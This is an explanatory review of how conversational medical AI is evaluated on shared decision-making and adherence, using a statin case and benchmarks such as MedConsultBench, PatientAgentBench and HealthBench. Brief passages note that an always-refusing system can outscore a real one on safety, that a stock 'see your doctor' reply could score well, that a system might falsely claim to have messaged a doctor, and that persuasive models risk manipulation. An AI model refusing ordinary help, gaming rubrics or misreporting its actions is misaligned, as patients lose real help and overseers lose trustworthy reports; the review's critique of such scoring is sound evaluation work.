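# Shared decision-making and patient adherence as evaluation targets for conversational medical AI

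## What patient counselling is meant to achieve

In patient counselling, a clinician explains a condition and its possible treatments, addresses the patient's questions and worries, and helps the patient decide what to do. Conversational AI systems now do some of this work. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues note in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) that people use these systems before and after appointments to put test reports into plain words and to prepare questions. But they can also invent sources, overlook a patient's other illnesses, or present a population average as firm advice for one person.

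These systems run on language models, programs that learn patterns in very large amounts of text and use them to write replies. To test one as a counsellor, evaluators usually score its conversations against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Because reading thousands of transcripts is slow, they often use an LLM judge, a language model that applies the rubric to another model's conversation. The patient may also be simulated, with a language model or scripted program playing the part. Teachers use simulated patients to train clinicians too, as in *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* (2026). The resulting score is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what evaluators care about.

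### From conversation to health

Counselling affects health mostly through a chain of steps:

conversation → understanding → choice → behaviour → health

The patient hears an explanation, understands some of it, and uses that understanding to accept or decline a treatment. A patient who accepts has to collect the medicine and keep taking it, often for years, before it can have its full effect, good or bad. A process score, which rates the conversation itself, covers only the explanation. A transcript may also contain hints about the patient's understanding and decision, for instance when the patient repeats a risk figure correctly or announces a choice, and a rubric can award marks for them. But people forget figures and change their minds after the conversation, and when a program plays the patient, there is no later behaviour to measure.

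In *Concordance, adherence and compliance in medicine taking*, a 2005 research review for Britain's National Health Service, Horne, Weinman and colleagues concluded that clear information is essential but does not guarantee that patients take their medicine. Summaries of the literature differ on whether involving patients in decisions improves their health. According to *Crafting Care That Fits* (2020), it often leaves clinical outcomes unchanged, though it tends to improve what patients know and how they feel. *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* cites studies that link it with better adherence and health. Both can be right, since such a link would also appear if healthier patients took more part in their consultations.

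Even if a counselling system's users take more tablets, an evaluator cannot infer that the system improved their health. *Medication nonadherence* (Chapman and Chan, 2025) reports that the odds of dying were 0.55 times as high among people who reliably took an active medicine as among people who did not. For people who reliably took a placebo, a dummy pill, the figure was 0.56. Something other than the drug must account for most of that difference, perhaps the other healthy habits of people who take tablets reliably. Researchers call this the healthy adherer effect.

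### A patient offered a statin

A hypothetical patient has a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. A clinician offers a statin, a tablet that lowers cholesterol. The patient dislikes the idea of taking a tablet every day and is afraid of muscle pain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the statin cuts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from 10% to 7.5%. Of 1,000 people like this one, 100 would have a heart attack or stroke without treatment and 75 would with it, so 25 avoid one. Treatment doesn't change this outcome for the other 975, because 900 would not have had a heart attack or stroke anyway and 75 have one despite taking the tablets. Nobody can tell in advance who the 25 will be.

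A clinician could tell a patient that a statin lowers their cardiovascular risk by a quarter, or that 40 people must take it for ten years for one of them to benefit. Both statements are true, but they give different impressions of the benefit. Neither figure accounts for how much this patient minds taking a daily tablet or how frightening they find the prospect of a stroke, so the numbers alone can't settle whether they should take the statin.

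### Decisions that depend on what the patient values

A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically reasonable options in which the best option depends on what the patient values. The standard example is early breast cancer. *Preference-sensitive care*, a brief from the Dartmouth Atlas Project, an American group that maps how medical practice varies by region, describes the choice between removing the breast and removing only the tumour. Trials found about the same survival with either operation. Removing only the tumour preserves the breast but can mean radiation and a continuing risk that the cancer returns in the same place. A broken hip is different because surgeons agree that they should repair it, and patients in great pain want them to.

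Clinicians are poor judges of what patients would choose. In the early 1990s, 48% of older women with early breast cancer around Elyria, Ohio, had breast-sparing surgery, compared with fewer than 12% in Columbus. The Dartmouth Atlas Project thinks it unlikely that women's wishes differed that much between neighbouring regions, and attributes the gap to local surgeons' opinions. It also describes a Canadian study in which only 14% of people with knee pain whom doctors had judged suitable for surgery wanted it.

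Whether the statin decision belongs in this class is debatable. Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick (2009), in *Dual equipoise shared decision making*, distinguish preference-sensitive care from effective care, where evidence shows that the benefit clearly outweighs the harm and every suitable patient should receive the treatment. They reserve shared decisions mainly for "dual equipoise", in which clinician and patient both accept that more than one option is reasonable. They mostly exclude the management of long-term conditions, where the clinician has a recommendation and the task is to help an ambivalent patient change a habit and keep to it. They call this behaviour support. Elwyn, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians*, are less strict. They argue that options are rarely perfectly balanced and that shared decision-making is relevant whenever it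 is reasonable to offer alternatives.

On the illustrative numbers, the second view fits the statin patient better because the benefit is worthwhile but small for any one person, and the burden is daily. If the tablet helped 250 people in 1,000 instead of 25, most clinicians would probably consider the decision settled and turn to encouragement. An evaluator has to decide which kind of case a test contains before scoring it, since warmly encouraging the patient to take the tablet is good behaviour support but poor decision support when the choice is still open.

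### Shared decision-making

In shared decision-making, patient and clinician compare reasonable options together and choose one that fits the patient's informed preferences. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, gave the idea its classic form, with life-threatening illness in mind. They listed four characteristics:

- at least two people take part, the physician and the patient
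- both share information
- both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment
- they reach an agreement on the treatment to implement.

Two years later, Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999), in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, compared the shared model with two alternatives. In the paternalistic model, the doctor chooses and the patient goes along. In the informed model, the doctor supplies the facts about every relevant option, and the patient weighs them and decides alone. Only the shared model involves both parties in every stage, and there the doctor may state a preference and give reasons.

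*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) divides shared decision-making into three kinds of talk for teaching purposes. In team talk, the clinician would tell the statin patient that there is a choice, offer support in making it, and ask what the patient hopes for from the years ahead. In option talk, the clinician would compare the tablet with the alternatives, including no tablet, using the figures per 1,000 and whatever they know about muscle pain. In decision talk, they would ask what matters most to the patient and work towards a choice on that basis. A conversation can move back and forth between the three, or spread over several visits. The model was developed in consultation with researchers, clinicians and some patients, so it reflects what people in the field consider good practice but does not establish that patients fare better for it.

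The 2025 primer by Elwyn and colleagues treats agreement, the last of the four characteristics listed in 1997, as welcome but no longer as the goal. It also accepts postponing a decision, or taking no action, as a proper result. Its contributors were advocates of shared decision-making, as they acknowledge, and few came from cultures that put less weight on individual autonomy. The change still matters for scoring. Suppose the statin patient ends with "I would rather not, but ask me again next year", while the clinician still favours the tablet. The conversation would not meet the 1997 criterion of agreement, but it may have gone very well by the primer's standard.

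A grader could mistake several other practices for shared decision-making, including informed consent. A patient who hears about a statin's risks and agrees to take it has consented, even if nobody mentioned an alternative or asked what the patient cared about. The patient representatives who worked on the primer pointed out that sharing a decision takes more than asking "Is this OK for you?" at the end of a visit.

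Persuasion is harder to separate, because a clinician who shares decisions may still make a recommendation. The primer advises waiting to do so until the patient has expressed their own view. Some ethicists allow more persuasion than this. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes four models of the clinician-patient relationship from the bioethicists Emanuel and Emanuel. Two correspond roughly to the paternalistic and informed models above. In the interpretive model, the clinician helps patients work out their own values, while in the deliberative model the clinician argues without coercion, like a friend or teacher, for the course that seems most worthwhile. Zohny and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, the same breast cancer case with instructions for each counselling style in turn, and it produced a recognisable dialogue in all four.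 No patients took part, but the exercise shows that a system's counselling style depends partly on its instructions, so a rubric has to specify how much persuasion is acceptable. Zohny and colleagues also warn that the persuasive abilities of language models could lead to unintended manipulation.

Shared decision-making should follow the patient's informed preference, which may differ from what they first ask for. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England's health service, gives professionals a duty to help patients decide based on an understanding of likely benefits and risks rather than on misconceptions. If the statin patient says that these tablets ruin everyone's muscles and the system answers that it respects this choice, the reply is polite but the patient has learned nothing. A patient's preference also cannot settle every question. The primer's example is refusing measles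 vaccination, which involves obligations to other people.

Some AI tools use data about similar people to predict what a patient would want. Di Palma and colleagues insist that such a prediction must not replace the patient's own account when the patient can give one.

### Adherence, compliance and concordance

A patient who has accepted a plan may or may not follow it. Horne and colleagues define compliance as "the extent to which the patient's behaviour matches the prescriber's recommendations". Adherence is the extent to which it matches *agreed* recommendations, so the plan is the patient's as well as the prescriber's. Concordance first meant the process in the consultation by which doctor and patient reach an agreement that includes both their views, and later widened to include support with taking the medicine. Counting tablets cannot measure concordance because it describes a relationship,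 and Chapman and Chan observe that the term never caught on widely.

Non-adherence can be unintentional or intentional, and one patient can show both in the same month. It is unintentional when patients mean to follow the plan but something practical prevents them, such as poor memory, stiff fingers or the price of the prescription. Intentional non-adherence arises from beliefs and motives. A reminder may help a patient who forgets their statin on weekends away, but a patient who stops taking it after getting a sore leg needs a conversation about muscle pain and perhaps a different dose or drug.

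The usual estimate is that 30% to 50% of patients do not take their medicines as recommended, but Chapman and Chan suspect that this is too low because most studies miss people who never start. They cite a review of 33 studies in which 17% of patients with long-term conditions never collected a newly prescribed medicine. The figure was 25% among patients with raised blood fats, who are commonly prescribed statins. Some of these patients may have agreed to the prescription despite doubts that nobody had asked about.

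### When the patient says no

An informed refusal is a patient's decision, made with adequate understanding, not to take a recommended treatment. NICE tells professionals to accept it even when they disagree, if the patient has the necessary information and the capacity to decide. Capacity means being able to understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, weigh it, and communicate a decision. A patient can have capacity without agreeing with the doctor. If the professional thinks the refusal could do harm, they should record both the decision and the information the patient received.

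The statin patient might hear the figures, repeat them accurately, and conclude that a 25-in-1,000 chance of avoiding an event does not justify ten years of tablets. Shared decision-making has then succeeded. A count of patients taking statins goes down by one. The two standards can part in the other direction as well:

| What the statin patient does | As a shared decision | In a count of patients taking the tablet |
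|---|---|---|
| Understands the figures and declines | Success | Failure |
| Declines, believing that statins ruin everyone's muscles | Failure | Failure |
| Gives in to pressure and takes the tablet | Failure | Success |
| Understands the figures, accepts and takes the tablet | Success | Success |

Strictly speaking, the patient in the first row is not non-adherent, because there was no agreed plan to depart from. But a pharmacy record shows only that nobody collected the prescription. Adherence counts based on such records therefore measure something closer to compliance.

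There is still a strong case for caring about the count. *COPD*, a review of treatment for chronic lung disease, opens with a remark by the former US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop: "Drugs don't work in patients who don't take them". Horne and colleagues endorse the view that better ways of supporting adherence might do more for public health than any advance in particular treatments. They would focus on cases where the evidence for a medicine is strong or where missed doses are dangerous, and their examples include HIV, tuberculosis and the prevention of heart disease. On the illustrative figures, if 1,000 people like the statin patient decline, 25 of them will have a heart attack or stroke that the tablet would have prevented. Respecting their choice does not make those events less serious. If they declined because of a mistaken belief about muscle pain, they were harmed by a choice they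 might not have made with better information.

Yet Horne and colleagues also write that adherence is not always a "good thing". The prescription may be wrong for the patient, or the patient's needs may have changed since it was written. They assume that adherence is beneficial only when the prescriber has chosen an appropriate medicine and the patient could influence the decision as much as they wanted. On that reading, adherence is a worthy goal when the patient has accepted the plan, but not when the patient has made an informed decision to refuse it.

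An evaluator can respect both concerns by judging the decision first and measuring adherence only among patients who agreed to treatment. But a system that let every doubtful patient decline without discussion would then have high adherence figures, because only the keenest patients would remain. So the evaluator also needs to know how many patients declined, and how many of those understood what they were declining.

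## How benchmarks score a counselling conversation

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a fixed procedure for scoring how a system handles them. Three recent benchmarks cover conversations about health, and they score the quality of counselling in quite different ways.

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a full online consultation. The model takes the patient's history, makes a diagnosis, proposes a treatment plan and answers follow-up questions. In the last stage, the patient may state a preference or raise a problem with cost or access, and the model has to revise the plan. The benchmark has 22 metrics, 12 primary and 10 secondary, and draws much of its material from 35,792 anonymised consultations in 17 medical departments. The researchers, who work at Meituan, a Chinese online services company known for food delivery, tested 19 models.

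A program plays the patient. During history taking, it matches each question to one of 100 types found in the real consultations, such as when a symptom began, and gives the facts filed under that type. It answers any other question with a stock deflection. This makes the test repeatable, but it could disadvantage a system that asks the statin patient early on what they hope for from the next ten years, because the program can't answer such questions unless doctors in the data often asked them.

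*PatientAgentBench*, by Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon (2026), tests systems that also act for the patient, for example by booking an appointment or requesting a repeat prescription. A language model plays the patient, with a medical record, a backstory and one of six personalities. Ten models went through the same 1,200 scenarios, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Two LLM judges then scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, using 102 criteria, and the published figures are averages of the two judges' scores.

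HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses 5,000 fixed conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 48,562 different criteria, and 262 physicians helped build it. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the system under test writes only one reply, to the user's last message, and the grader compares that reply with a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation. So a system can ask the statin patient what bothers them about daily tablets, but the test ends before the patient answers.

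### Scoring the counselling itself

MedConsultBench has a metric called Adherence-Oriented Counseling, which applies to the follow-up stage. An LLM judge gives each of the system's replies three scores between 0 and 1:

- clarity: whether the advice is concrete and easy to understand
- practicality: whether the reply takes account of the patient's constraints and suggests steps they could manage
- empathy: whether it acknowledges the patient's feelings or concerns.

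The score for a reply is the plain average:

reply score = (clarity + practicality + empathy) ÷ 3

Averaging the reply scores gives a score for the case, and averaging the cases gives a score for the model.

Suppose the statin patient has agreed to try the tablet and asks how they will ever keep it up, given how much they dislike the idea. One system answers warmly that many people feel this way and tells them, very clearly, to take it every night without fail. It offers nothing to make that easier. Another system is cooler and a little wordy, but it suggests keeping the tablets beside the toothbrush, explains whom to contact if their muscles ache, and proposes a review after three months. A judge might score the two replies like this:

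| Reply | Clarity | Practicality | Empathy | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The replies tie under the benchmark's formula because warmth and clarity make up for advice the patient can't follow. The last two columns show alternatives an evaluator could use. The geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores) penalises an uneven reply somewhat, and taking the lowest score penalises it heavily.

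Averaging over replies can also hide a bad reply. If nine replies score 0.8 and one scores 0, the conversation gets 0.72, which is higher than a conversation in which all ten replies score 0.70. The reply that scored 0 might be the answer about muscle pain, which could decide whether the patient keeps taking the tablet.

The formula also has no term for accuracy. A reply that falsely assures the patient that statins never affect muscles could be clear, practical and kind, and score close to 1. MedConsultBench covers accuracy in other metrics, including a yes-or-no judgement of whether each follow-up reply suits the patient's question. The formula doesn't depend on whether the patient has agreed to treatment either, so a reply that gently urges the statin patient to take the tablet could score highly while the patient is still deciding.

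Qiao and colleagues don't report Adherence-Oriented Counseling scores for any of their 19 models, so it is hard to say how current systems would do on this metric. They evidently ran it, because they report how closely the judge agreed with clinicians who scored the same material (a kappa of 0.72).

They do publish some scores for the Shared Decision-Making Behavior Index. For this index, an LLM judge reads a summary of the whole encounter, which software has condensed around the points where decisions were made. It scores three behaviours from 0 to 1, and the index is their average:

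index = (preference elicitation + option presentation + trade-off discussion) ÷ 3

Preference elicitation means asking about the patient's values, preferences or way of life. Option presentation means offering more than one reasonable option, with pros and cons, when the case calls for it. Trade-off discussion means explaining in plain language what the patient would gain and give up with each option.

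Qiao and colleagues give index scores of 0.52 for Qwen3-32B, 0.66 for GPT-5.1 and 0.70 for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since superseded all three. The scores are hard to interpret without the three component scores behind each one. A system that set out the options and trade-offs perfectly but never asked what the patient cared about would score (0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67. That is close to GPT-5.1's result, but the system would be following the informed model of decision-making rather than the shared one. A system that did all three things moderately well would get the same score.

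The index also doesn't cover the decision itself. A system could ask the statin patient what matters to them, compare the tablet fairly with no tablet, and then recommend the tablet without mentioning anything the patient had said. None of the three scores would necessarily fall. The paper includes the judge's instructions for several metrics but not for either counselling index, so a team that wants to use these indices has to write its own instructions and may get different scores from the same conversations.

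PatientAgentBench includes shared decision-making as one of eight parts of a dimension called clinical helpfulness, alongside empathy, health education and finding the right specialist, and does not score it separately. One criterion is that the system "involves the patient in choosing between alternatives rather than deciding for them". This describes well what the statin patient needs, but the rubric's example preferences are about which specialist to see, when, and whether in person or remotely. Another criterion, about giving enough context for an informed choice in complex decisions, fits the statin decision better. Even so, a system could do well on shared decision-making in many scenarios by offering a choice of appointments.

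Each level of the 1-to-5 scale includes everything the lower levels require, so strengths can't offset a missed requirement as they could in an average. To reach 3 for helpfulness, a system must acknowledge every concern the patient raised. If it ignores a patient's fear of muscle pain, it can't score above 2, however kind and clear it is about everything else. For patients with complicated medical histories, the rubric calls for a short check even when the request is routine, for example by asking whether they have been taking their medicines as prescribed. Noticing a problem with adherence and acting on it can help a system reach 5 for helpfulness.

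The ten models averaged between 3.57 and 4.23 on helpfulness, and each reached the pass mark of 3 in 89% to 100% of its conversations. The helpfulness score is a single number covering eight parts, so readers can't tell from the top model's 4.23 how well it shares decisions.

The two benchmarks can also score the same sentence differently. "You must be so worried" might earn credit for empathy in MedConsultBench, but in PatientAgentBench it counts against the system's conversational quality if the patient has not expressed worry.

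### Checking the plan against the patient

A different way to score counselling is to look at the plan that comes out of it. In MedConsultBench's follow-up stage, the patient might explain that they can't afford a medicine or refuse injections. The Dynamic Constraint Satisfaction Ratio is the share of such cases in which the revised plan passes two tests:

- the new plan meets the patient's constraint
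- quality of the new plan ≥ *t* × quality of the original plan.

The threshold *t* is 0.9 when the case involves one of the benchmark's core diagnoses (the most likely or most dangerous ones) and 0.8 otherwise. Quality combines safety with how much of a reference treatment the plan includes.

Suppose the statin patient can't afford the branded tablet in a plan with a quality score of 0.80. Under the stricter threshold, the new plan has to score at least 0.72. Regardless of how sympathetic the tone is, a cheaper generic version of the same drug should pass, while a cheap vitamin supplement would fit the budget but fail on quality.

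The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed in 49% of cases and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, in 18%. Qiao and colleagues derived a corresponding figure of 81.4% from real consultations, but the comparison is rough because those doctors were treating their own patients, not sitting the test. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest published score for shared decision-making behaviour, so a system can apparently discuss preferences fairly well and still fail, about half the time, to produce a sound plan that respects them.

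Because the ratio's quality test is relative, a revision of a poor original plan can pass without being good. A more serious problem for counselling is that the ratio makes little allowance for informed refusal. If the statin patient understands the figures and says they want no tablets at all, a plan without the statin meets the constraint, but it would probably fail on the formula as written because it lacks the reference treatment. The measure therefore suits patients who have accepted treatment and need it to fit their lives, but it is a poor test of the decision whether to accept treatment.

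A secondary metric, the Concern Addressing Rate, comes closer to measuring what the statin patient needs from the conversation. For each case, annotators list the worries the patient will raise, such as long-term side effects or childcare. The judge reads the system's three replies after each worry first comes up and decides whether they addressed it adequately. A system that addresses the statin patient's fear of muscle pain but ignores their dislike of daily tablets scores 0.5. GPT-5.1 scored 0.76 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.73, the reverse of their order on the shared decision-making index. Both gaps are small and are reported without margins of error, so neither ranking is reliable.

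### Averages and gates

Developers and buyers often want a single score for each system, and how evaluators combine the metrics into that score can matter as much as the metrics themselves. In MedConsultBench, both counselling indices are secondary metrics and carry no weight in the ranking. History taking makes up 0.55 of the total, diagnosis 0.20, treatment planning 0.15 and follow-up 0.10. The follow-up weight is split equally between the constraint ratio and the yes-or-no judgement of replies, at 0.05 each. A developer who wanted a higher ranking would gain far more by improving the system's questions about symptoms. Qiao and colleagues write that they based the weights partly on how each metric related to treatment results and harm to patients, but they don't publish those relationships.

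A weighted average lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another, so the benchmark adds a gate, a condition that a model must meet regardless of its other scores. If any of a model's plans breaks a hard safety rule, for instance by combining two drugs that interact dangerously, the model's total can't exceed 0.45.

The published results don't follow this rule. All 19 models proposed some drug pairs with severe interactions, so all of them should have a total of 0.45 or less, but 13 have higher totals, up to 0.808. Perhaps the published table shows scores from before the cap was applied. Either way, a high total isn't evidence that a model met the safety condition.

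If the cap did apply, those thirteen models would all tie at 0.45. Gates that cover a whole test generally have this problem, because they treat a model that makes one dangerous proposal in a thousand cases the same as a model that makes one in ten. Judge errors add to the problem. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations, a faultless system would get about 12 violations in 1,200 scenarios and fail.

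PatientAgentBench has no gate on its total. Some errors force a score of 1 for clinical safety, such as missing obvious emergency symptoms or claiming to have messaged a doctor when no message went out. But safety then enters a weighted average, with a weight of 2.0 out of 8.3. A conversation with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would get

(2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) ÷ 8.3 = 4.04

out of 5. In practice an error that serious would often lower other scores as well. But 4.04 is higher than the average total of six of the ten models. Vatanparvar and colleagues are open about this. They warn that the total "is not a safety gate" and advise readers to check each dimension separately. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a total of 4.25. It passed on safety in 98% of conversations, which leaves about 24 failures in 1,200. On triage, meaning the judgement of how urgently a patient needs care and where,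 it passed in 88%.

An average over cases can also hide a system's poor performance with some kinds of patient. GPT-5.5's triage scores differed by 0.79 points between the personality types it handled best and worst, and across the ten models the hardest patients were sceptical, stoic or terse. The statin patient, who has doubts and may not volunteer them, could easily be one of these. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the leading models' average HealthBench scores doubled within a year, while their worst-case performance remained about a third lower than their average.

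Applying conditions to each case avoids some of the problems of applying a gate to the whole test. Qiao and colleagues took a similar approach with three models. Scored on diagnosis alone, Gemini 3 Pro got 0.76 and Qwen3-32B got 0.55. When the models also had to meet all the requirements for proper questioning, safe treatment and successful revision, these scores fell to 0.52 and 0.21. The ranking stayed the same, but Qwen3-32B lost more than half of its score because many of its correct diagnoses came with failures elsewhere in the consultation.

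A system that does nothing can also pass a gate that only looks for harm. On 50 cases, Qiao and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with three deliberately useless systems. One always refused to give medical advice, one asked everyone the same questions, and one proposed diagnoses and treatments at random. The system that always refused scored 0.95 on regimen safety, above GPT-5.1's 0.91. It scored zero for gathering information and zero for diagnosis, so it would not do well on the benchmark as a whole.

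They did not run this check on either counselling index, and it would be worth doing. The reply "I can see why this worries you, and the best next step is to talk it over with your doctor" is clear, feasible and kind. A system that always gave the statin patient this reply might score quite well on Adherence-Oriented Counseling without telling the patient anything about statins.

For counselling, it seems best to set a few conditions for each conversation and publish the share of conversations that meet them all. A conversation with the statin patient might fail if the system said something false about muscle damage, ignored either of the patient's worries, or kept pressing after an informed refusal. Constantly referring the patient to a doctor would also fail, because it leaves both worries unanswered. The benchmark would also publish separate scores for qualities such as clarity and empathy,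 but these couldn't offset a failure.

### Reusable and case-specific criteria

Evaluators also have to choose between using the same criteria for every conversation and writing new ones for each. PatientAgentBench uses one set of 102 criteria for all conversations. HealthBench mostly uses criteria written for a particular conversation, and Vatanparvar and colleagues say only 14% of them could apply to other cases. They see this as a limitation because physicians have to do new work for every new scenario. Reusable criteria also leave no answer key for a model to memorise if the test ends up in its training data.

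OpenAI has made nearly the opposite argument. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark developed with more than 80 mental health experts, criticises most earlier mental health tests for concentrating on emergencies and measuring success with "broad, predefined criteria". Each company is defending its own design, but both objections have some merit.

For the statin patient, a reusable criterion might require the system to explain the benefits and harms of each option accurately. An LLM judge needs correct information about those benefits and harms to apply it. If the judge makes the same error about statins as the system it is scoring, it will miss the error. A physician writing a criterion for this case alone could require the system to give the benefit as about 25 in 1,000 over ten years, so that the judge only has to check for that figure.

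But physicians can also write their own preferences into a rubric. If a criterion is "recommends starting a statin", a system that helps the patient reach an informed refusal loses marks. The regional differences in breast cancer surgery suggest how far medical opinion can replace patients' preferences. For a preference-sensitive decision, a case-specific rubric has to describe a good process and accept more than one choice. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, HealthBench and its successor, HealthBench Professional, assess accuracy, safety, communication quality, awareness of context, completeness and referral to medical care when needed. Shared decision-making is not on the list, although physicians could include it in the rubric for a particular conversation.

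The choice of cases and criteria also strongly affects HealthBench scores. OpenAI has published results for some of its older models on the full benchmark and two variants. Consensus keeps only criteria that at least two physicians validated, and Hard consists of 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Model | Full HealthBench | Consensus | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 92.8% | 31.6% |

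The Consensus column alone makes the two models look nearly equal and both very good. Scores on Hard later rose to 40%, according to *Universal Medical Intelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with OpenAI's Karan Singhal. Vatanparvar and colleagues write that HealthBench Professional also selects for difficulty and has physicians adjudicate its rubrics.

OpenAI still uses HealthBench for its current models. Scores also depend on the evaluation's settings. According to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results less than three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Two HealthBench scores are comparable only if they come from the same variant and set-up.

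Rubrics that list what a good answer contains may also favour long written answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 matched or beat physicians' written replies in all five of HealthBench's scoring areas. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat replies to medical questions. A doctor with the statin patient in the room might say two sentences and ask a question, which would probably miss many rubric items that a long reply includes.

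A related weakness of reusable criteria is that developers can write them into a system's instructions. Vatanparvar and colleagues did this openly in a case study, using their benchmark's scores and explanations to draft new instructions on clinical screening and safety without changing the underlying model. The total score rose by 0.21 points, and pass rates came close to 99% on every dimension. The new instructions may well have made the system better for patients, but an independent test would be more convincing because the same benchmark guided the changes and measured the improvement.

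MedConsultBench's Concern Addressing Rate combines the two kinds of criteria on a small scale. The judge answers the same question in every case, but the list of worries is specific to each patient. An evaluator could extend this approach to all of counselling by giving the judge a short file for each case. The statin patient's file would contain the figures per 1,000, the reasonable options, the two worries, and a note that no marks are lost whether the patient accepts or declines the tablet.

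## Choosing the patients: simulated, acted or real

An evaluator must first decide what kind of conversation to score, who will be the patient, and which clinicians, if any, to compare the system with. Google's research on its experimental medical conversation system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), illustrates most of these choices. The researchers have tested versions of AMIE with simulated patients, actors and real patients, and have compared it with physicians who typed and physicians who spoke.

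### One reply or a whole conversation

The simplest test fixes the conversation up to a certain point and scores only the system's next reply, as HealthBench does. Every system gets the same prompt, so scores are easy to compare, and the evaluator can isolate one skill at a time. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces 500 such tests for a version of AMIE that sees and hears the patient over video. Each test used a short clip containing something the system should notice, such as a cough or a painful movement, and a language model graded the response.

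AMIE averaged 59% on these tests, but only 29% on those about the patient's emotional state and mood. Physicians who reviewed its full consultations with actors gave it 82% for empathy. The 29% and the 82% can both be right, because a doctor can sound kind without noticing that a patient looks miserable. An evaluator who had scored only full consultations could easily have missed this weakness.

But a single reply can't show whether a system finds out what the patient hasn't said. The statin patient might begin with "Do I really need this?" and mention muscle pain only when asked what worries them. If the test prompt already includes that worry, the evaluator has done part of the system's job. A single reply also can't show whether the patient understood it, or whether the system would change its approach after hearing the patient's answer.

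### Simulated patients

Simulated patients make it easy to test whole conversations. A program can play the statin patient a thousand times overnight, and the evaluator can change one detail, such as the patient's age, to see its effect. Nagda and colleagues used simulated patients while developing AMIE. Across 20 scenarios, the full system scored 87%, compared with 71% for a version without the components that plan the consultation and track what the patient shows. They used such scores to choose between versions, and they warn that simulations can't replace studies with actors and physicians.

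A large experiment at Oxford gives a reason for that caution. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK short descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants.

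| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

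In the transcripts of conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below their results with the full scenario, partly because people left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message lacked information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 people supplied more later. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many people didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

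The simulated patients did better than people, and evaluators can't easily correct for the gap because the two groups didn't reliably struggle with the same scenarios. When the task was naming conditions, simulated patients' scores on a scenario were unrelated to people's scores on it, and when the task was choosing care, they were only weakly related. The simulated patients were also far too consistent compared with people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none.

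Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024. All three models are now old, so the percentages don't estimate how people would do with a current system, which may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help users or only widen the gap between the information a model contains and what people get from it. The simulated patients also followed only one set of instructions, and better instructions might produce more realistic patients. An evaluator who relies on simulated patients should therefore first check them against people, using the same cases and the same system.

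The difficulty is probably greater for a treatment decision. A simulated patient instructed to fear muscle pain from statins may drop that fear as soon as it receives a reasonable explanation. The Oxford participants were only imagining their symptoms, so even that study doesn't show how people behave when they are ill themselves and would have to take the tablets.

### Patient actors and the OSCE

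Long before language models, medical schools needed a way to test how students behave with patients. No two real patients are alike, and a bad consultation could do harm, so schools turned to the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). According to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Google's 2025 study of AMIE in *Nature*, an OSCE often has 8 to 12 stations, each simulating a clinical situation. At a typical station, the candidate has a fixed time with a trained actor who plays the patient from a script, while an examiner scores the consultation against a checklist.

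An actor can hesitate, misunderstand and say afterwards how the conversation felt. Actors can also follow the same script with a system and with doctors, so evaluators can compare them on the same case. The 2025 study compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in this way, using text chat and 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India. The actors didn't know whether they were chatting with AMIE or a physician. They rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 measures, and specialist physicians who reviewed the consultations rated it higher on 30 of 32.

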